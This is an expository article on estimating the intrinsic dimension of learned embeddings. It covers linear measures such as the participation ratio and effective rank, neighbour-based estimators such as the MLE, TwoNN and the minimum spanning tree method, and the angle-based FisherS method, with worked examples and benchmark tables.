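# Intrinsic dimension of learned embeddings as a measure of representational capacity, and its limits

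## What is the intrinsic dimension of a set of embeddings?

A neural network turns each input, such as an image, a sentence or a position on a map, into a list of numbers called an embedding, or representation. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per number. The number of axes is the ambient dimension, which the network's designer sets, usually at a few hundred to a few thousand. The points for a whole dataset tend to lie on or near a thinner shape inside this space rather than filling it. The intrinsic dimension (ID) is the number of independent directions in which a point can move while staying on that shape. A curve has an ID of 1 and a surface an ID of 2, however many axes the space has. Mathematicians call such a shape a manifold when it is smooth.

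The intrinsic dimension (ID) of a set of embeddings can be much smaller than the number of coordinates. Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, estimated an ID of 16 for a face-recognition embedding with 512 coordinates and 19 for a general image embedding of the same size. Rao, Rußwurm and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations*, studied networks that embed geographic locations in 256 to 512 coordinates and found IDs of roughly 2 to 10. They proposed the ID as a measure of information content that needs no labels. If it does measure information content, a developer could use it to compare models without first building a test task.

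### From parameters to a definition

The term "intrinsic dimension" (ID) comes from signal analysis, where Bennett used it in 1969 for the smallest number of parameters a signal generator needs to closely approximate every signal in a collection. Suppose a generator has one knob for pitch and one for loudness, and each recording of its output consists of a thousand measurements. The recordings are points in a thousand-dimensional space, but their ID is 2 because they have only two degrees of freedom.

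This works when someone can count the parameters, but not when all we have is a list of points. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, point out that a single curve can pass through every point of any finite dataset if it may bend sharply enough, so one parameter would always suffice. Such a curve scrambles which points are neighbours, but a dataset doesn't record its true neighbourhoods, so the data can't strictly rule the curve out. They conclude that only the support of the underlying distribution (the region where it places its probability) has an ID. An estimate of that ID is computed from a finite sample and may be wrong.

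The definition that suits embeddings best looks at how probability accumulates around a point. Let $\mu(B(x,r))$ be the share of the distribution inside a ball of radius $r$ centred on the point $x$. The pointwise dimension at $x$, which Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, trace to Young (1982), is

$$d_\mu(x)=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r},$$

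provided the limit exists. In words: shrink the ball and watch how fast its contents shrink. If the points spread evenly along a curve, halving the radius halves the contents. On a surface the contents fall to a quarter, and on a $d$-dimensional shape they fall by a factor of $2^d$. The exponent $d$ is the dimension, and the ambient space plays no part in it. Mathematics has several other definitions, among them the Hausdorff dimension (built on covering a set with ever smaller pieces), but Binnie and colleagues note that on a smooth manifold, given a reasonably behaved distribution, they all return the same number.

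Taken literally, the definition gives the token embeddings of a language model an intrinsic dimension of zero. Language models have a finite vocabulary of tokens, the words and word fragments they process, so the embeddings of those tokens are a finite set of isolated points. A small enough ball around one of them contains only that point, so its contents stop shrinking as the ball does, and the limit is zero. Schulte and Rügamer extend the result to the hidden layers for finite sequences of tokens, though not to image models.

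### A curve in sixteen coordinates

The following example illustrates most of the distinctions below. An angle $\theta$, uniformly distributed around the circle, is mapped to the sixteen numbers $(\cos k\theta, \sin k\theta)$ for $k = 1$ to $8$. The ambient dimension is 16, but the true ID is 1 because $\theta$ alone fixes the point and the image is a closed loop.

Moving $\theta$ by a small amount $\delta$ moves the point by about $14.3\,\delta$ (the square root of $1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + 8^2 = 204$), so a small ball of radius $r$ holds about $r/45$ of the curve. Doubling the radius doubles this fraction, as expected for a one-dimensional set. This holds well up to a radius of about 2, but it breaks down badly at larger radii because the loop is far from flat. A ball of radius 3.8 holds a tenth of the loop, and a ball of radius 4.6 holds all of it. A set of about twelve dimensions would show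 the same tenfold gain from a radius only a fifth larger, so the apparent dimension of the curve depends on the scale at which it is measured.

Noise distorts the estimate at small radii. If we add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each coordinate, the number of points in a ball of radius below about 0.01 grows like the sixteenth power of the radius, because noise spreads in every direction. The true ID is then strictly 16, but the value of interest is the 1 that appears at intermediate radii. *Estimating the effective dimension of large biological datasets using Fisher separability analysis* (Albergante, Bac and Zinovyev, 2019) describes the same trade-off in practice: a neighbourhood should be large relative to the noise but small enough for the shape inside it to look flat. In real embeddings, there may be no neighbourhood size that meets both conditions.

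Brains supply a natural counterpart to the example. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, describe recordings from cells in mice that track the direction of the animal's head. The joint activity of the cells lay on a ring with an ID of 1, and position on the ring gave the direction of the head, but the ring was twisted like an elastic band and took up many more linear dimensions than one. (Their name for the linear count is "embedding dimensionality", which has nothing to do with embeddings in the sense used here.)

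### Local and global values

The pointwise dimension can differ from one point to the next. The local ID is its value around one point, and a global ID is a single value for the whole set. If the local value is the same almost everywhere, as it is for the loop, that value is the obvious choice for the global ID. Otherwise, the global ID depends on the method used to get it. Suppose half the points lie on a flat sheet and half on a separate curve. The Hausdorff dimension of the union is 2, the larger of the two parts' dimensions. The ordinary average of the local values is 1.5. The harmonic mean, which Rao and colleagues describe as the usual way to combine local estimates from one common estimator, is 1.33.

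None of the three would show that the data consist of a sheet and a curve. *LIDL* (2022) raises this objection to global methods in general and adds that real datasets often lie on several manifolds at once. Schulte and Rügamer cite evidence of this in image collections, where different classes appear to lie on disconnected manifolds with different IDs. Albergante and colleagues doubt that a manifold is always the right model, because data may branch or form tiny, unstable clusters with no overall shape. Their estimator, FisherS, uses the angles between points and returns an "effective" dimension even for such data, which stretches the term beyond the definition above.

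### Linear measures of dimension

An older way to count dimensions is principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular axes along which the data vary most. The variances along these axes are the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the covariance matrix, and the simplest linear dimension is the number of large eigenvalues. The user chooses the cutoff. According to Jazayeri and Ostojic, a common choice is to keep enough of the largest eigenvalues to account for 80% of the total variance. Kaiser's rule instead keeps only eigenvalues above the mean.

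Both rules give the wrong dimension for the loop. Its sixteen coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1/2, so all sixteen eigenvalues are equal. Reaching 80% of the variance takes thirteen components, while Kaiser's rule keeps none, since no eigenvalue exceeds the mean. The same analysis works much better on a small neighbourhood, because a short piece of the loop is nearly straight and yields one dominant eigenvalue. Many ID estimators rely on this.

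The participation ratio does away with the threshold:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is $D$. Adding one tiny eigenvalue barely changes the ratio but raises the rank of the matrix (the number of nonzero eigenvalues) by one. For this reason, *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the ratio as a softer count. The ratio also equals $r/(1+c^2)$, where $r$ is the rank and $c$ is the standard deviation of the nonzero eigenvalues divided by their mean, so it falls further below the rank as those eigenvalues become more uneven.

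Effective rank makes a similar correction by way of entropy. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, defined it in 2007 for any matrix with singular values $\sigma_k$ as

$$\mathrm{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

The effective rank runs from 1, when only one singular value is nonzero, up to the rank, which it reaches only when all the nonzero singular values are equal. For a covariance matrix the singular values are the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) applies the formula to the matrix of embeddings itself, whose singular values, for centred data, are proportional to the square roots of the $\lambda_k$. With two eigenvalues, 9 and 1, the participation ratio is 1.22, the effective rank of the covariance matrix is 1.38 and that of the embedding matrix is 1.75. *Differential Functionalism*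 (2026) uses "effective rank" for the participation ratio, so a reported effective rank is hard to interpret without knowing both the formula and the matrix it was applied to.

The linear measures can overestimate the ID, as they do for the loop, or underestimate it, as they do for a flat sheet 100 units long and 1 unit wide with points spread evenly over it.

| Measure | Loop in 16 coordinates | Sheet, 100 by 1 |
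|---|---|---|
| True ID | 1 | 2 |
| Rank of the covariance matrix | 16 | 2 |
| Components for 80% of the variance | 13 | 1 |
| Participation ratio | 16 | 1.0002 |
| Effective rank of the covariance matrix | 16 | 1.001 |

The ID depends only on whether the points vary along a direction, not on how much. The participation ratio and the effective rank weight directions by variance and ignore curvature. Unlike them, the rank is always an upper bound on the ID, since a shape cannot have more dimensions than the flat space that contains it.

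### What "capacity" can mean

Researchers often treat the ID as a measure of representational capacity, a term that covers at least three quantities. The first is the number of directions the embedding uses, which is how Rao and colleagues define the ID. The second is the number of bits the embedding stores about its input. Gong and colleagues mean this when they write that the ID determines the "true capacity" of a representation, and they appeal to a linear relation between ID and Shannon entropy, which measures information in bits. The third is the number of classes that a simple classifier can separate. This motivates RankMe, which relies on a theorem by Cover that a linear classifier fits its training data better as the rank of its input rises.

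Two curves can have the same ID but differ in how many arcs a single linear threshold can divide them into. One of the loop's coordinates is $\cos 8\theta$, which changes sign sixteen times on the way round, so a single threshold on that coordinate separates eight arcs from the eight arcs between them. An ordinary flat circle also has an ID of 1, but a straight line can cut it into at most two arcs.

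A high ID is usually read as richness and a low one as compression. This reading follows most naturally from treating ID as a count of the independent directions in which embeddings vary near a point. If there are many, the network has kept many distinctions among similar inputs; if there are only one or two, it has merged or discarded the others. Rao and colleagues read their maps of local ID this way and call the low regions "compressive". But a good classifier also discards distinctions, and the same researchers count a low ID in the last hidden layer of a small classifier, trained on top of the embeddings, as a sign that the embeddings suit the task. So neither a high nor a low ID is good in itself, even when measured accurately.

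### Two other quantities with the same name

Machine learning papers also use "intrinsic dimension" for properties of a network's weights, which have no direct connection with the shape of its embeddings. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) asked how many adjustable numbers a network needs to learn a task. They started with $D$ random weights $\theta_0$, drew a random $D \times d$ matrix $P$, and trained only a short vector $\theta^{(d)}$, setting the network's weights to $\theta_0 + P\theta^{(d)}$. They then raised $d$ until performance reached 90% of that of a network trained normally. For a network with 199,210 weights that classified handwritten digits, this happened at a $d$ of about 750. Across twenty networks of different widths and depths, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the measured dimension varied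 by a factor of only 1.33. This dimension measures how hard the task is for a given kind of network, not how many directions the resulting embeddings occupy.

In the other usage, intrinsic dimension describes the path that a network's weights trace during training. Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, treat this path as a fractal and compute its dimension from how the points along it join into clusters as the scale grows. Under certain assumptions, they prove an upper limit on the gap between a network's error on training data and on new data, and this limit rises with the path's dimension. In their experiments the dimension correlated strongly with the measured gap, so in this usage a low value is a good sign. *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024) extended those tests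 and found that theory and experiment disagree in some cases.

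## How is the dimension estimated from distances between neighbours?

The pointwise dimension is a limit as the radius shrinks to zero, which no finite sample can reach. Distance-based estimators therefore use the smallest balls that contain a few neighbours, and infer the dimension from how quickly distance grows with neighbour rank. On a curve, a point's twentieth-nearest neighbour is typically about twice as far away as its tenth, whereas on a ten-dimensional set it is only about 7% farther, because $2^{1/10}\approx 1.07$.

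### The maximum likelihood estimator

The best-known distance-based estimator is the maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) from Levina and Bickel's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (2004). It uses a ball around a point $x$, small enough that the data inside are nearly flat and their density barely changes. The sample points in the ball can then be treated as a homogeneous Poisson process, in which the expected number of points in a region is proportional to its volume and counts in separate regions are independent. The volume of a $d$-dimensional ball of radius $t$ is proportional to $t^d$.

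Let $T_j$ be the distance from $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour. Once we know $T_k$, the $k-1$ closer neighbours are spread uniformly through the ball of radius $T_k$. The chance that one of them lies within a fraction $u$ of that radius is the ratio of two volumes:

$$P\left(\frac{T}{T_k}\le u\right)=\frac{(uT_k)^d}{T_k^d}=u^d.$$

The density of the data cancels, so the method never has to estimate it. The ratio has probability density $d\,u^{d-1}$, and the log-likelihood of the $k-1$ observed ratios $u_j=T_j/T_k$ is, up to a constant,

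$$\ell(d)=(k-1)\log d+(d-1)\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log u_j.$$

Its derivative is $(k-1)/d+\sum_j\log u_j$. Setting this to zero and solving for $d$ gives the estimator:

$$\hat d(x)=\left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

Suppose the five nearest neighbours lie at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The logarithms of $T_5/T_j$ for the inner four are 0.69, 0.36, 0.22 and 0.11, which average 0.34, so the estimated ID is the reciprocal, 2.9. If the inner four distances were closer to 1.0, the logarithms would be smaller and the estimate would be higher.

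With so few neighbours, the estimate is too high on average. Levina and Bickel showed that its expected value under the Poisson model is $d(k-1)/(k-2)$. Dividing the sum by $k-2$ instead of $k-1$ removes the excess, which lowers the estimate in the example from 2.9 to 2.2. The corrected estimate has variance $d^2/(k-3)$, so at $k=20$ its standard deviation is 24% of $d$. If the true ID is 10, the estimate from a single point with twenty neighbours will often be 8 or 12.

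### From many local estimates to one

Levina and Bickel averaged the local estimates over all points to get a global value. MacKay and Ghahramani argued in 2005 that the maximum likelihood estimate is instead the harmonic mean of the local estimates, and Binnie and colleagues summarise their argument. If every point has the same $d$ and the neighbourhoods are treated as independent, the log-likelihoods of all the points add up. Their sum is largest when $\hat d$ is the inverse of the average log-ratio over the whole sample, which equals this harmonic mean.

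Two points with average log-ratios of 0.05 and 0.15 have local estimates of 20 and 6.7. The ordinary mean of these estimates is 13.3 and the harmonic mean is 10. The ordinary mean is higher because inverting a small number exaggerates its random error. The difference is largest when $k$ is small. At $k=3$, the uncorrected local estimate is on average twice the true ID, and taking the ordinary mean over a million points would not reduce this bias. The bias of the harmonic mean disappears as the number of points grows.

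Neighbourhoods overlap, so they aren't independent. Levina and Bickel argued that $n$ points behave like roughly $n/k$ independent groups, so the variance of the global estimate still falls in proportion to $1/n$. In their simulations with Gaussian data, the standard deviation calculated by assuming independent points was 0.7 to 1.3 times the actual one.

Taking the median is another way to limit the effect of extreme local estimates. Benkő, Stippinger and colleagues (2022), in *Manifold-adaptive dimension estimation revisited*, studied a simpler local estimator, $\ln 2/\ln(T_{2k}/T_k)$. On 1,000 points spread uniformly over a square, the mean of its local values rose towards infinity as $k$ fell to 1, while the median stayed near 2. At $k=1$ the log-ratio follows an exponential distribution with rate $d$, whose median is $(\ln 2)/d$, so dividing $\ln 2$ by the log-ratio gives local values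 with median $d$.

### TwoNN and its relatives

TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses only the two nearest neighbours of each point. It is the case $k=2$, in which each point has a single log-ratio, $\log(T_2/T_1)$. Under the model, this log-ratio averages $1/d$, so the estimate is the inverse of its mean over the sample. If the mean is 0.1, the estimated ID is 10, and the second neighbour is typically about a tenth farther away than the first.

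The original form of TwoNN fits a line instead. The ratio $\rho=T_2/T_1$ has the cumulative distribution $F(\rho)=1-\rho^{-d}$, so $-\log(1-F)=d\log\rho$. The user estimates $F$ at each observed ratio as the share of the sample at or below it, then plots $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log\rho$. The slope of the best-fitting line through the origin is $\hat d$. Facco and colleagues advised dropping the largest ratios before fitting, because the upper end of the plot is noisy. With enough data, the two versions agree.

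Gride generalises TwoNN to more distant pairs of neighbours, such as the fourth and the second. Schulte and Rügamer applied it to language models with six pairs, from the second and first neighbours up to the 64th and 32nd. Using more distant neighbours avoids the short distances at which noise dominates.

The method of moments (MOM) divides the mean distance to the neighbours by the distance to the $k$-th neighbour. Under the distribution $u^d$, the mean ratio is $m=d/(d+1)$, so $d=m/(1-m)$. The five distances above give $m=0.725$ and an estimated ID of 2.6.

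TLE (the name refers to "tight localities") is meant for very small neighbourhoods and also uses the distances between the neighbours themselves. With twenty neighbours, it measures each of the 380 ordered pairs twice, which gives 760 terms, compared with nineteen ratios for the MLE. A ball around one of the neighbours would extend beyond the original neighbourhood, so TLE adjusts the distances to compensate. It assumes that the ID is about the same throughout the neighbourhood. The terms are far from independent, so the gain in precision is smaller than 760 independent terms would give.

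### The minimum spanning tree dimension

A different approach starts from the whole sample. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of straight links that connects all the points. Put $n$ points in a $d$-dimensional region of fixed size. Each has about $1/n$ of the volume to itself, so neighbouring points lie about $n^{-1/d}$ apart. The tree has $n-1$ links, and its total length $L$ therefore grows as

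$$L\propto n\cdot n^{-1/d}=n^{(d-1)/d}.$$

On a curve, the tree's length stops growing because new points only divide the existing links. On a surface, four times as many points make the tree twice as long. On logarithmic axes, the plot of $L$ against $n$ is a line with slope $m=(d-1)/d$, which gives $d=1/(1-m)$. A slope of 0.5 means an ID of 2, and a slope of 0.9 means an ID of 10.

In *IDEST*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) used this method on image embeddings to predict the accuracy of classifiers built on them. They drew random subsets of increasing size from 50,000 embeddings, computed the tree for each and fitted the line. The dimension that Birdal and colleagues computed for training paths is the same quantity under another name, because the lengths of the tree's links are the scales at which clusters of points merge.

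The tree method handles uneven density well. Costa and Hero proved that, for independent draws from a smooth compact manifold, $L/n^{(d-1)/d}$ converges to a constant as $n$ grows. The density affects only that constant, which shifts the fitted line up or down without changing its slope.

The method's weakness is its last step, which inverts $1-m$. At high dimensions the slope $m$ is close to 1, so the inversion magnifies any error in it. Binnie and colleagues calculate that a slope too high by $\epsilon$ turns an ID of $d$ into $d/(1-\epsilon d)$. If the true ID is 10, an error of 0.01 gives 11.1, an error of 0.05 gives 20, and any error above 0.1 gives a negative estimate. If the true ID is 2, an error of 0.05 gives only 2.2.

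### What breaks the neighbour methods

The derivation of the MLE assumes that the data are flat at the scale of the neighbourhood, that the density is constant across it, and that the points are drawn independently. TwoNN, Gride, MOM and TLE rely on the same assumptions.

**Flatness.** A curved set folds back towards the point, so a ball around the point fills up faster than it would if the set were flat, and the estimate tends to come out too high. Levina and Bickel's examples may show this. They estimated 3.1 for a 481-frame video of a hand rotating along a one-dimensional path, and 4.3 for 698 images of an artificial face that varied in lighting and two angles of view. The true IDs should be 1 and 3, just as the loop in sixteen coordinates has an ID of 1. Levina and Bickel found both estimates reasonable, arguing that it takes several basic views, such as front and profile, to represent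 all the poses. But that argument is about linear dimension, and curvature, noise or both are likelier explanations for the excess.

Curvature affects TwoNN least because it uses the smallest possible neighbourhoods. Bi and Lafaye de Micheaux (2025, *Manifold Dimension Estimation*) tested six estimators that assume flatness and found TwoNN the most robust to curvature.

The estimate assumes that density is constant within a small ball around each point. A steady slope in density causes little error, because the extra points on one side of the ball make up for the missing ones on the other. Peaks and gaps cause larger errors. For example, if the density on a curve falls to zero at some point and rises in proportion to the distance on either side, the number of neighbours around that point grows with the square of the radius. The estimated ID there is 2, although a curve has dimension 1. At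 a sharp peak in density, the neighbours crowd in close and the estimate is too low. The estimate is also too low near an edge, because the part of the ball beyond the edge is empty. Rao and colleagues worried about this in embeddings of geographic locations, where climate zones and coastlines change the spacing of the points, so they preferred an angle-based estimator for their global comparisons.

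The estimator assumes that points are sampled independently, and near-duplicates, such as two crops of one photograph, often violate this. A sample with a mean log-ratio of 0.1 has an estimated ID of 10. If 1% of its points had a near-copy a thousand times closer than their next neighbour, each of those points would contribute a log-ratio of 6.9, raising the mean to 0.168 and lowering the estimate to about 6. Dropping the largest ratios, as Facco and colleagues advised, protects against this.

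Points that are too evenly spaced cause the opposite error. Mordacq and colleagues placed up to 200 points at equal intervals along a helix, a curve with an ID of 1 in three-dimensional space. As they added points, the TwoNN estimate diverged to infinity and the MLE did not converge to 1, but the tree method did.

A straight row of equally spaced points shows how the estimate can go wrong. Every point except the two at the ends has one neighbour on each side at the same distance, so $T_2/T_1=1$ and the log-ratio is zero. The end points contribute $\log 2$ each. The mean log-ratio is therefore $2\log 2/n$, and the estimate, which is its inverse, is 144 for 200 points and doubles whenever the number of points doubles. The formula does not cap the estimate at the ambient dimension, here 3, because distances alone don't show how many coordinates the points have.

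The MLE does better because it uses more neighbours, but adding points does not remove its error. In the interior of the row, the neighbours lie at 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and so on times the spacing. The spacing cancels in every ratio, so with $k=20$ the estimate is 1.2 for any number of points. With $k=100$ it is 1.05. The tree is about as long as the curve for any number of points, so its slope is near zero and the estimate is near 1. The growth theorem also assumes independent draws, but the tree's length depends on the typical spacing of the points, which shrinks at the same rate whether they are regular or random.

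How much this matters for embeddings depends on the inputs. Mordacq and colleagues point out that self-supervised training, in which a network learns without labels, makes the embeddings of different training inputs depend on each other. Some of these training objectives deliberately spread the embeddings out, which could space them more evenly than chance and raise neighbour-based estimates. But a trained network is a fixed function, so if new inputs are drawn independently, their embeddings are independent too. The helix example is therefore more relevant to training data than to held-out data, and most relevant to location networks that are given a regular grid of map coordinates.

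### Choosing k

In theory the MLE converges to the true ID if $k$ grows without limit while $k/n$ goes to zero, so that each point has many neighbours, all of them very close. In a fixed sample, using more neighbours means including more distant ones. A small $k$ gives noisy local estimates and measures the data at the shortest distances, where noise matters most. With a large $k$, curvature, changes in density and edges affect the estimate.

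The loop from the previous section, with its noise of 0.01 per coordinate, shows that the right choice depends on sample size. Noise alone puts two points about 0.06 apart, and the loop stays nearly flat up to a radius of about 2.

| Points on the loop | Distance to 1st neighbour | Distance to 20th neighbour | What works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.45 | about 4 | TwoNN |
| 1,000 | about 0.045 | about 0.9 | MLE with $k=20$ |

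With 100 points, the distances TwoNN uses are well above the scale of the noise and well below that of the bends, while the MLE's neighbourhoods at $k=20$ span the bends, giving an estimate of about 2. With 1,000 points, the nearest neighbours are closer together than the scale of the noise, so the TwoNN estimate rises well above 1, while the MLE with $k=20$ gives about 1.1. More data can therefore make an estimator worse if $k$ stays the same, because the neighbourhood shrinks to the scale of the noise.

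Levina and Bickel found the same dependence in a five-dimensional Gaussian cloud whose coordinates they made increasingly correlated until it collapsed to a line. The estimated ID stayed about the same until the correlation was very close to 1, whereas the participation ratio has already fallen to 2.5 at a correlation of 0.5. Near the collapse, the estimate depended on the sample size, because 100 points were too sparse to distinguish the cloud from a line and 2,000 were not.

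Changing $k$ has less effect on the scale when the dimension is high, because the radius of the neighbourhood grows as $k^{1/d}$. Going from 10 neighbours to 100 makes the radius ten times larger on a curve but only 1.26 times larger on a ten-dimensional set. Increasing $k$ also makes each local estimate less noisy, with the theoretical standard deviation falling from 24% of $d$ at $k=20$ to 10% at $k=100$. Rao and colleagues used 20 neighbours for their global values, which average over the whole sample, and 100 for their maps of local ID, which show each point's estimate separately.

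No value of $k$ suits every dataset. In Levina and Bickel's simulations, the best range differed for each combination of dimension and sample size, though the estimate was fairly stable beyond the first few values of $k$. For simplicity, they averaged over $k=10$ to 20. Binnie and colleagues expected the bias to grow steadily with $k$, but it did not always do so. It is safer to compute the estimate over a range of $k$, or with Gride over a range of neighbour pairs, and look for a stretch where it stays level. If there isn't one, the data may have different dimensions at different scales, which a single estimate would not show.

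## How does FisherS estimate the dimension from angles?

FisherS estimates the dimension from the angles between points, whereas distance-based estimators use how quickly the number of points in a neighbourhood grows with its radius. It standardises the data, measures the angle between each pair of points as seen from the centre, and counts the pairs that lie in nearly the same direction. Such pairs are common in two dimensions and extremely rare in twenty, so their frequency indicates the dimension.

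### Separating one point from all the others

FisherS grew out of work on repairing AI systems without retraining them. If a pedestrian detector gets one image wrong, an engineer could add a small corrector that recognises the network's internal vector for that image and overrides the output. The corrector must not change the output for any other image. The simplest corrector is a flat boundary that separates that image's point from all the others. In two or three dimensions such a boundary rarely exists, because a typical point has others all around it.

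Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, proved that in high dimensions it nearly always exists. They considered $M$ points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. A smaller ball of radius $r$ around the same centre holds only a fraction $r^n$ of the volume, so nearly all the points lie close to the surface. Now place a flat boundary at distance $r$ from the centre, facing one of the points. That point lies beyond the boundary unless it fell in the inner ball. Any other point lies beyond it with probability at most $\rho^n/2$, where $\rho=\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Adding up all the ways to fail shows that every point has a boundary of its own with probability at least

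$$1-Mr^n-\tfrac{1}{2}M(M-1)\rho^n.$$

In 100 dimensions, with $r=1/\sqrt{2}$, this guarantees that 2.7 million points are all separable with probability above 99%. In 20 dimensions, it covers only four points. These bounds are loose, and *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (2020) raises the figure for 100 dimensions to more than 2 billion. Separating a single point is easier. *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2016) gives a probability of about 0.996 for separating one random point from a billion others in 50 dimensions.

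The boundary in these theorems is a Fisher discriminant, a standard linear classifier that gives FisherS its name. Once the data are standardised, it needs no fitting. A point $x$ is separable from a point $y$ with margin $\alpha$ if

$$(x,y)\le\alpha\,(x,x),$$

where $(x,y)$ is the inner product and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. If all points have length 1, the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them, and $x$ and $y$ are inseparable when their cosine exceeds $\alpha$. A margin of 0.88 corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees.

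### From separability to a dimension

If separation becomes easier as the dimension rises, the rate at which it fails can serve as a measure of dimension. Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*. They took the probability that a random point is inseparable from a given one, averaged it over the data, and looked for the sphere with uniformly distributed points that has the same average. The "efficient dimension" of the data is the dimension of the space containing that sphere.

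On a uniformly covered sphere this probability is the same for every point. It equals the share of the sphere's surface that lies within a cap around the point, out to the angle whose cosine is $\alpha$. In high dimensions almost all of the cap's area is close to its rim, which gives a simple approximation:

$$p=\frac{(1-\alpha^2)^{(n-1)/2}}{\alpha\sqrt{2\pi n}}.$$

The version of the formula in *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2018) has $n-1$ under the square root. Albergante and colleagues replaced $n-1$ with $n$ after finding that the formula then also worked in low dimensions. At $\alpha=0.88$, the changed formula gives a share of 0.059 in three dimensions, where the exact value is 0.060. It gives 0.152 in two dimensions (exact value 0.158) and 0.453 in one dimension (exact value 0.5).

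| Dimension $n$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs with a cosine above 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.059 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.00018 | 0.00000007 |

Each added dimension cuts the share by a factor of between two and three, so a rough count of pairs gives a fairly precise estimate of the dimension. If the measured share is 20% too high, the estimate falls by only about 0.2.

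### The algorithm

Albergante, Bac and Zinovyev made this idea into a general-purpose estimator in 2019. It has six steps.

1. Subtract the mean from every point, so that the centre of the data is at the origin.
2. Find the principal components and keep those whose variance is more than $1/C$ of the largest. The default is $C=10$.
3. Whiten the data: divide each remaining coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all have a variance of 1.
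4. Divide each point by its length, which moves it onto the unit sphere.
5. For each point, find the share of other points whose cosine with it exceeds $\alpha$. The average of these shares is the inseparability probability $\bar p$.
6. Find the dimension $n$ for which the formula gives $\bar p$.

The second step removes low-variance components because the third, whitening, stretches every direction to the same size, so a direction containing only faint noise would otherwise count as much as the main one. Gorban and colleagues took the value 10 from a rule of thumb in statistics that correlations between variables are "modest" while the largest eigenvalue is less than ten times the smallest. The cutoff is abrupt, so a component with 11% of the leading variance counts in full while one with 9% is dropped.

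The fourth step discards each point's distance from the centre, so a solid ball and its surface look the same, although the surface has one dimension fewer. Bac and Zinovyev (2020) point this out in *Local intrinsic dimensionality estimators based on concentration of measure*, and they estimated the dimension of a ten-dimensional sphere as 11.

The last step has an exact solution. Write $L=-\ln(1-\alpha^2)$, which is positive. Squaring the formula and rearranging gives

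$$(Ln)\,e^{Ln}=\frac{L}{2\pi\,\bar p^{\,2}\alpha^2(1-\alpha^2)}.$$

The Lambert function $W$ is defined as the solution of exactly this kind of equation: if $we^w=v$, then $w=W(v)$. Hence

$$\hat n=\frac{1}{L}\,W\!\left(\frac{L}{2\pi\,\bar p^{\,2}\alpha^2(1-\alpha^2)}\right).$$

Suppose 1% of pairs have a cosine above 0.88. Then $L=1.489$, the argument of $W$ is about 13,600, and $W$ is 7.5, so the estimate is $7.5/1.489 = 5.0$. The estimate need not be a whole number, and it can exceed the number of coordinates because the formula doesn't include that number. The Python library scikit-dimension has an option, off by default, to cap the estimate at the number of coordinates.

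### Choosing the margin

If the directions were spread uniformly, every margin would give about the same dimension. Real data give a different value for each margin, so the user has to choose one. Bac and Zinovyev tested this on 2,000 points from solid balls of two to ten dimensions. Small margins gave biased estimates. From seven dimensions upwards, the largest margins that still left some inseparable pairs gave unstable estimates, because only a handful of those pairs remained.

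The usual compromise is a margin somewhat below the largest one at which at least one pair is still inseparable. A figure in the 2019 paper uses 0.8 times that largest margin, and the paper calls the resulting estimate "ad-hoc". scikit-dimension's *Source code for skdim.id._FisherS* (2020) tries twenty margins from 0.60 to 0.98 and uses the one nearest to 0.9 times the largest usable value. Under its default settings, the chosen margin is never above 0.88, and it is exactly 0.88 whenever some pairs have a cosine above 0.98. High-dimensional data lacks such pairs, so the margin is lower, and the sample size limits the largest dimension that FisherS can detect.

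The program also computes an estimate at each margin. If these estimates are about the same, the data resemble a uniform sphere at every angle, and the single number is a fair summary. Otherwise, the number depends on the rule for picking the margin.

### The 2019 benchmark

Albergante and colleagues compared FisherS with seven other estimators on 17 datasets. Sixteen were synthetic shapes of known dimension, each with 2,500 points and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The other was 698 face images with three degrees of freedom, which Levina and Bickel had also used. These are ten of the 17 results.

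| Dataset | True ID | Coordinates | Components kept | FisherS | MLE | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 1 | 13 | 3 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| Flat set | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Face images | 3 | 4,096 | 28 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Curved set | 4 | 8 | 8 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Curved set | 6 | 36 | 12 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 6.3 |
| Sphere | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11.0 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Curved set | 12 | 72 | 24 | 17.4 | 14.7 | 13.2 |
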